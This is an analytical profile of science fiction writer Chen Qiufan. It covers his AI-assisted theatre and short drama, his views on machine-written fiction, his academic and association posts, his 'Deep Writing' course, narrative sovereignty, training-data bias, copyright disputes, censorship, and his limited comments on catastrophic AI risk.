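Chen founded Thema Mundi, which his biography from Penguin Random House, one of his publishers, calls a "content development studio". A speaker biography for a 2021 Fast Company event lists him as its founder and chief creative officer. It may be the production studio he had already set up when Quartz profiled him in about 2018. Neither biography mentions a film, game or series that the studio made. It is uncertain whether Thema Mundi is still active, and there is no good reason to credit it with his later productions.

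*Black Box Game* (黑盒游戏) is an immersive play, in which the audience moves through the setting and takes part. In his 2025 article, Chen describes a system of AI-designed characters through which players converse with an AI civilisation. Players freely explore a future world and talk at length with artificial agents played by actors, and each conversation can change the direction of the plot. Chen writes that this completely changes linear narrative and turns passive readers into active participants.

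He overstates AI's role in this. Interactive theatre gave audiences such choices long before language models, and a good actor can improvise an answer to almost anything. Chen doesn't explain what the actors do and what the AI system does, so it is hard to judge what the technology adds. He is more convincing when he says that a writer on a project like this needs to understand visual language, interaction design and perhaps some programming as well as prose.

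### The short drama

"The Magic Brush" also became an AI-assisted short drama in 2026, with Chen as head writer and Liu Cixin as literary supervisor. Global Times reported in June that the drama had passed 100 million online views. Short dramas, also called micro dramas, have brief, fast-moving episodes that people mostly watch on their phones.

One hundred million views is a large audience for a story about a blocked writer, but not exceptional for the format. Xinhua's *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry* (2026) reports that an AI-generated drama about a feng shui master reached the same number within 12 hours on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Sixth Tone's *Handmade* describes *Enemy*, an eight-episode drama made by an amateur team without AI, which passed 800 million views.

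Such figures also call for caution in general. Global Times does not name a platform or explain how the views were counted. A series total usually adds up the views of each episode, so one viewer can be counted many times. Xinmin Weekly, a sister magazine of 新民晚报, looked into another AI drama, about the Han dynasty general Huo Qubing, and found that media reports of its 500 million views and 80 episodes were wrong. It consisted of two films, roughly four and six minutes long. An executive in the business told the magazine that paid promotion was the largest cost of an AI drama, and that a producer who bought it on Douyin might keep only one or two million yuan of profit from ten million in revenue. A high view count may therefore reflect advertising spending as much as audience interest.

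Three people, supported by a team of nearly 20, did the main work on the Huo Qubing films in 48 hours over four days. They chose 95 final images from 1,700 that the AI had generated, or about one in 18. Chen describes a similar selection process in his writing, where he kept one outline in 15. He argues that AI lets small teams make films with large ideas on low budgets, and cites the short science fiction drama 太阳坠落之时, which cost about a million yuan and, by his account, achieved effects that would once have needed tens of millions. Global Times doesn't give a budget for *The Magic Brush* or explain which parts of the production used AI.

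### Can AI write great fiction?

Chen is enthusiastic about working with AI but has a low opinion of its unedited prose. "AI-generated text is too smooth, like glass that leaves no fingerprints," he told Li in September 2026. He said that human experience is rough and imperfect by comparison, and that "good literature needs friction". In December 2026, 中新网 summed up his view as "good stories are hard for AI to write" in the headline *作家陈楸帆：好的故事很难由AI写出来*.

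His own experiments complicate the complaint about smoothness. The 2017 program produced jerky, confused text with flashes of poetry, and Chen liked some of it enough to build a story around it. Smoothness is thus a trait of later models and may not be a permanent limit of machine writing. A developer who wanted rougher prose could train a model to produce it, much as the 2020 team trained theirs to imitate Han Song.

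His claim is also partly about how readers respond, which can be tested. A fair test would give people unlabelled stories by writers and by current models, all written to the same brief, and ask which they prefer. Chen cites no such comparison. The Shanghai contest wasn't one, because it had no human readers. The success of *Enemy* isn't a substitute either, because many viewers knew that its makers had avoided AI and may have liked it partly for that reason. For now, "too smooth" is an experienced writer's judgement of drafts from his own prompts. It deserves some weight, but he is likely to notice the faults in AI drafts because he corrects them so often.

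In his article Chen makes a different argument, which does not depend on style. He writes that creativity means giving content a meaning as well as producing something new. In his view human authors contribute emotional resonance, make value judgements, pass on culture and construct meaning, and they should now see themselves as makers of meaning instead of producers of content. This fits his account of "The Magic Brush" quite well, because the AI could offer 15 outlines but Chen had a reason to care which one he used.

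At a symposium in Moscow in November 2026, Chen told the Russian news agency Sputnik that AI might one day become a great science fiction writer, but not in the next ten years. He explained that AI has no intentions of its own at present and does nothing until someone instructs it.

The ten-year figure looks too confident. By Chen's own account, AI went from confusing its pronouns to writing near the human average between 2017 and 2020, and he gives no reason why the remaining progress should take more than three times as long. Intention is also a doubtful obstacle if it means starting work unasked. *The Algorithms for Life* began with a request from a publisher, and readers don't think less of a story because an editor commissioned it. The argument is stronger if "intention" means wanting to say something, but a model without that might still write a story that readers admire, and they couldn't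 tell from the text that the intention was missing.

In Moscow, Chen left open the question of who should be considered the author of a story written by an AI. He said the story might belong to the machine or to the people whose writing it learned from, and that engineers also contributed by building the model. One could call the story a collective work or recognise a non-human author, a choice he regards as both a legal and an ethical question.

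Chen is more worried about what happens to people who stop writing. In July 2026 he told China Education Daily that a generation that lost the ability to read, think and express itself would end up driven by its tools. Aliens conquer the Earth in much the same way in his story "The Bait", and he told China Newsweek that he now felt he had walked into that story. He has advised people to train their reading, thinking and self-expression deliberately, like muscles.

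## Offices, teaching and public positions on AI

Chen also speaks about AI as an office-holder and teacher. The table lists his posts outside the technology industry. Most of the dates come from the staff page at Hong Kong Metropolitan University, last updated in August 2025, and from his July 2026 interview with China Education Daily. Others come from *Qiufan Chen*, an undated biography on the website of the Berkley Center, a research centre at Georgetown University. The biography mentions *AI 2041*, so it must be from 2021 or later.

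| Post | Organisation | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural leader | World Economic Forum, which holds the Davos meetings | 2018–2019 |
| Asia 21 Fellow | Asia Society, which promotes ties between Asia and the United States | 2021 |
| Member of the science fiction advisory council | XPRIZE | At some point in 2021 or later |
| Futurist-in-residence | SCI-Arc, an architecture school in Los Angeles | At some point in 2021 or later |
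| Visiting scholar | MacMillan Center, Yale University's centre for international studies | 2023–2024 |
| Artist-in-residence | Hong Kong Metropolitan University | February–March 2025 |
| Assistant professor | Hong Kong Metropolitan University | By June 2025, end unknown |
| Deputy director of the Science Fiction Literature Committee | China Writers Association | By June 2025, still in August 2026 |
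| Board member | China Science Writers Association, a body for popular-science writers | By August 2025 |
| Berggruen Fellow | Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank | By August 2025 |
| Professional writer | Shanghai Writers' Association, the city's official writers' body | By July 2026 |

The two national associations also promote younger authors. In March 2026 they brought several together at an event in Beijing, according to The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026). "Professional writer" is a formal position in China, usually with a salary, so Chen may have an employer again.

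### Is he president of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association?

The table omits the presidency of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association because accounts of it conflict. The association runs the Xingyun Awards and announces the finalists each year, as in Locus' *2024 Xingyun Awards Finalists* (2024). Chen's biography from Penguin Random House lists him as president, but it probably dates from before the autumn of 2021, since it names three of his books but not *AI 2041*.

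Two later biographies name a "Chinese Science-Fiction Writers Association", which is probably a loose translation of the same body. Startup Village's *Qiufan Chen*, a speaker page for a Russian start-up conference, lists him as its president, while the Berkley Center biography lists him as its honorary president. In November 2026 the Russian news agency Sputnik called him president of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association.

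Chen was probably president around 2021 and honorary president later, and Sputnik may have repeated an old title. Neither his Hong Kong staff page nor China Education Daily mentions the presidency, although the staff page lists a less prominent position, his seat on the board of the China Science Writers Association. A statement from the association would settle the matter.

Chen's latest prize is the Xingyun Award for best novel, which *Ocean Break* won the day after Sputnik's report. If Sputnik was right, he won the top prize of an association he led. In its report on the ceremony, China Youth Daily described him only as a science fiction writer.

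### Fellowships and university posts

For his fellowship, Chen planned to lead a storytelling project within the Vaster Than Empires programme, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Stanley Qiufan Chen*. The programme brings scientists, storytellers and media specialists together to imagine forms of intelligence larger than an individual human mind. He also planned to help organise a workshop where novelists, philosophers, political scientists and designers would speculate about how computing might change world politics. At another Berggruen Institute event, he discussed AI in Chinese science fiction with the writers Baoshu, Fei Dao and Xia Jia.

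His work in Hong Kong began with a short residency at HKMU. The university's *Exploring creativity in the AI Era* reports that he gave ten public lectures and workshops in February and March 2025. One session dealt with how machines change creativity, and another with how people have built imaginary worlds, from mythology to the metaverse. In an article published that June, Chen (2025) gave HKMU as his affiliation, so he must have joined its staff within about three months of the residency.

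It is unclear whether Chen still teaches at the university in Hong Kong. China Education Daily lists his posts in Beijing and Shanghai but not the one in Hong Kong. The omission is notable because the newspaper is for teachers and Chen discussed his classroom experience in the interview. An August 2026 essay by Chen gives only his title at the China Writers Association. He may have left the university by then, but author notes are often incomplete, and neither he nor the university appears to have announced a departure.

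### Deep Writing

Since 2023 Chen has run trial workshops called "Deep Writing" at Yale, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Hong Kong Metropolitan University. He thinks traditional creative writing courses no longer meet students' needs. He told China Education Daily that such courses often ask students to imitate an established author, which AI can do easily. Students still have to learn to tell imitation from original work.

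The course uses Causal Layered Analysis, a method that the futurist Sohail Inayatullah published in 1998 for examining an issue at four levels. Chen describes them in his 2025 article:

- **Litany:** the events and trends that the media report.
- **Social causes:** the economic, political and social forces behind them.
- **Discourse or worldview:** the assumptions and ideology that make a technology seem natural or desirable.
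- **Metaphor or myth:** the old stories and unconscious images beneath those assumptions.

The electronic waste in *Waste Tide* illustrates the four levels. At the litany level, a student would find news photographs of a polluted town. The social causes include cheap migrant labour, waste exports and officials who want growth. The worldview is a belief that newer devices are always better. The myth is the old idea that something disappears once its owner throws it away. A story that stopped at the litany would resemble a news report, while the myth might give a writer an image to build a novel around.

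Students then use AI tools to develop a future scenario into a script for several media, revising it repeatedly. Chen wants AI to reduce the time spent on research and early drafts so that classes can concentrate on method and value judgements. This is sensible if students already know how to research and draft, but beginners may learn judgement by doing that slow work themselves.

Chen writes that in several years of teaching he has seen a marked improvement in his students' creative ability. He gives no figures or comparison with another course, so the claim rests on his own impression.

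### Narrative sovereignty

In the same article, Chen calls for narrative sovereignty (叙事主权), by which he means a culture's ability to tell its own stories about technology. He adapted the term from cultural sovereignty and from data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data.

Chen begins his argument with the historian David Nye's point that stories about technology help create its social meaning. He lists the most influential stories: Jules Verne's submarine, Asimov's laws of robotics, William Gibson's cyberspace and Neal Stephenson's metaverse. Because Western writers supplied these concepts, he argues, the West has had more say over where AI should go. He says Chinese writers should answer with stories based on local experience and create a vocabulary that other cultures can share.

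Chen is right that science fiction influences the vocabulary of technology. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, after Neal Stephenson's metaverse. Fiction's influence on the technology itself is harder to show, and Chen cites no case in which a novel changed what an AI laboratory built.

Western fiction and journalism also shape how foreigners imagine China. *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, the introduction to a special journal issue, argues that the West has reduced Chinese workers to faceless data points. Chinese authors either resist such images or engage with them to help foreign readers follow their work, and *Waste Tide* is one example. Chen told Li in September 2026 that writers should not adapt Chinese stories to foreign expectations, because science fiction already "provides a common language".

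His August 2026 essay for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* suggests what he wants instead. He calls his method in *Raging Yingge* "Chaoshan futurism". In the trilogy, an AI system manages everyone's sleep, meals and travel, and people gradually forget their traditions. Women who left Earth embroidered a star map so they would not forget the way home. When the heroine and her brother become trapped deep in space, the taste of their grandmother's sweet rice cake and a fishing song their mother used to hum save them. Chen writes that no algorithm can copy such things.

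The AI in this plot is not especially Chinese. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster had already imagined people who let a machine run their lives and lost touch with the outside world. Chen's local knowledge matters more in the rescue, which depends on family cooking and a dance that hundreds of people perform together. The book supports a modest version of his argument, that writers from different places can imagine different responses to the same technology.

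### Training data and cultural review

Chen also applies the argument to language models. He writes that English makes up more than 90% of the training data for the GPT models and Chinese less than 3%. As a result, he says, a model writing a conversation within a Chinese family may give the characters Western individualist attitudes and miss the importance of the group in Confucian culture.

The figures are out of date. Chen takes them from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and they can't represent every later GPT model, let alone models from other companies. Chinese developers have also released powerful models, including DeepSeek, which Chen used for "The Magic Brush", so a Chinese writer in 2026 doesn't have to rely on a model trained mostly in English.

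Even a model trained on plenty of Chinese text could still be biased and portray family life badly. The best test would be to ask current American and Chinese models to write the same scenes and have Chinese readers judge them without knowing which model wrote which. Chen says such mistakes are common but doesn't cite a test of this kind.

He proposes four remedies:

1. A system of fair compensation for text in many languages, to make training data more diverse.
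2. Reviews by experts from different cultures while developers train and evaluate a model.
3. Prompting methods that help writers explain a cultural setting to an AI.
4. International cooperation on ethical standards for AI that draw on several cultures, to prevent what he calls "data colonialism" and "algorithmic imperialism".

Writers can use the third without anyone's permission. The second is the most difficult, because somebody has to choose the experts. Chinese people disagree about family duty, religion and politics as much as anyone else, and a government-appointed panel might approve only the official version of their culture. Chen doesn't explain who would appoint the reviewers or what would happen when they disagreed.

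### Copyright and the Fanqie protest

Chen favours copyright protection for people who make creative choices with AI. He calls a 2023 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court a milestone. The court held that copyright law protected an AI-generated image because a man had made an original intellectual contribution to it by designing prompts, setting parameters and selecting among the results. Chen considers guidance from the US Copyright Office the same year more conservative because it protects only the human contribution to a work.

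The two positions are closer than Chen suggests, since both depend on what the person contributed. They differ mainly over whether writing prompts and choosing results is enough. Chen acknowledges that courts still need to decide when a prompt is original and how to separate real contributions from token ones. He should have a fairly strong claim to his own work under either approach, because he rewrites extensively.

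He is also concerned about what AI companies take from authors. In 2024 the online fiction platform Fanqie Novel (番茄小说) added a contract clause that let it use authors' work to train AI without paying them. By Chen's account, thousands of authors stopped posting new chapters in protest, and the platform promised to ask for consent and pay reasonable compensation. He concludes that authors now produce data as well as literature, and that their work has a separate value as training material.

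His account of the outcome may be too favourable. In the headline of the July 2024 news report he cites, the platform replies only that authors could cancel the clause. That is much weaker than a promise to ask first and pay, because authors who don't notice the clause would get nothing. In the same headline, writers warn that they might stop updating, which is not yet a strike by thousands. Later reports may support Chen's version, but the one he cites is not enough to establish it.

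The student team whose model Chen used in 2020 built filters to imitate Liu Cixin and Han Song. Under the rule he wants for Fanqie, the team would have needed both writers' consent.

### Chinese stories and the Chinese state

The strongest argument against narrative sovereignty is that it can serve state messaging. Sovereignty normally belongs to governments, and a government that claims to speak for a culture can use the word to promote its own stories and suppress others. Chen's article is easy to use this way because he quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, three times and describes Chinese AI fiction as a strategic need in a contest for cultural influence. He ends by hoping that science fiction will help build a "community of shared future for mankind", one of Xi's main slogans.

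Chen's stated aim is broader than national promotion. In an opinion piece for the official newspaper 科技日报 (April 2025), he argued that people should not govern technology by a single set of values and should respect the wisdom of different traditions. The stories in *AI 2041* follow this principle, with settings that include India, Nigeria and Japan. His interest in Chaoshan culture goes back at least to *Waste Tide*, so he didn't take it up to please officials.

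Still, he defends variety between cultures much more clearly than disagreement within one. In 2020 he wanted to write a story about Californian independence, but his publishers advised against it because they feared censors would reject it. "It wasn't even about China," he told Yi-Ling Liu for her Wired profile. The obstacle was censorship at home rather than Western dominance, and his article on narrative sovereignty never discusses that censorship.

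Chen told Yi-Ling Liu openly that he adjusts his message when he speaks to the government, presenting science fiction as a tool for innovation and creativity. "I fill my message with *zheng neng liang*," he added wryly, using an official catchphrase meaning "positive energy". In the summer of 2020, film authorities had told science fiction filmmakers to "highlight Chinese values" and study Xi Jinping's thought. Liu writes that such measures made writers and publishers more afraid of a misstep.

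These remarks make it harder to tell what Chen believes in the 2025 article from what he included out of courtesy. Quotations from Xi are common in Chinese official journals and reveal little about an author's private views. The ideas Chen repeats in foreign interviews and in his novels, such as the value of local culture, are a better guide to his beliefs.

He also described pressure from abroad. Foreign readers often treat Chinese authors as either dissidents or tools of the Communist Party, and in 2020 Republican senators criticised Netflix's plan to adapt *The Three-Body Problem* because of Liu Cixin's politics. Chen thought that if the novel had first come out in 2021, the Chinese government might have censored it or the American government might have condemned it. "I stay away from politics, because—what do I know?" he said. Avoiding politics is difficult for a deputy director of an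 official committee who writes about national strategy, though he may see those duties as cultural work.

### Catastrophic AI risk

Chen does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. His comments on related subjects are easy to read too much into.

In 2022 he told Haime that he and Lee had chosen a more positive approach for *AI 2041* because films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had given the public a "false narrative" about AI. He said people urgently needed technology to confront the challenges ahead, but he didn't estimate how dangerous AI might become.

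In 2025 he gave more attention to safety in his writing. In 科技日报 he argued that fiction could help make AI safer and more responsible by helping people think early about how to govern it and by giving policymakers a wider range of views. In his journal article he asks writers to warn readers about the risks of technology. The dangers he discusses in detail are cultural bias, inequality, deepfakes and the exploitation of authors, which can do serious harm but don't threaten human survival.

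In July 2026 Chen told China Education Daily that stories about an "AI crisis" reflect present anxiety and uncertainty. He put climate change, which he certainly considers a real danger, in the same list, so the remark may sound more dismissive than it is. He does not regard science fiction as prophecy, so the deranged AI in *Ocean Break* is not a forecast.
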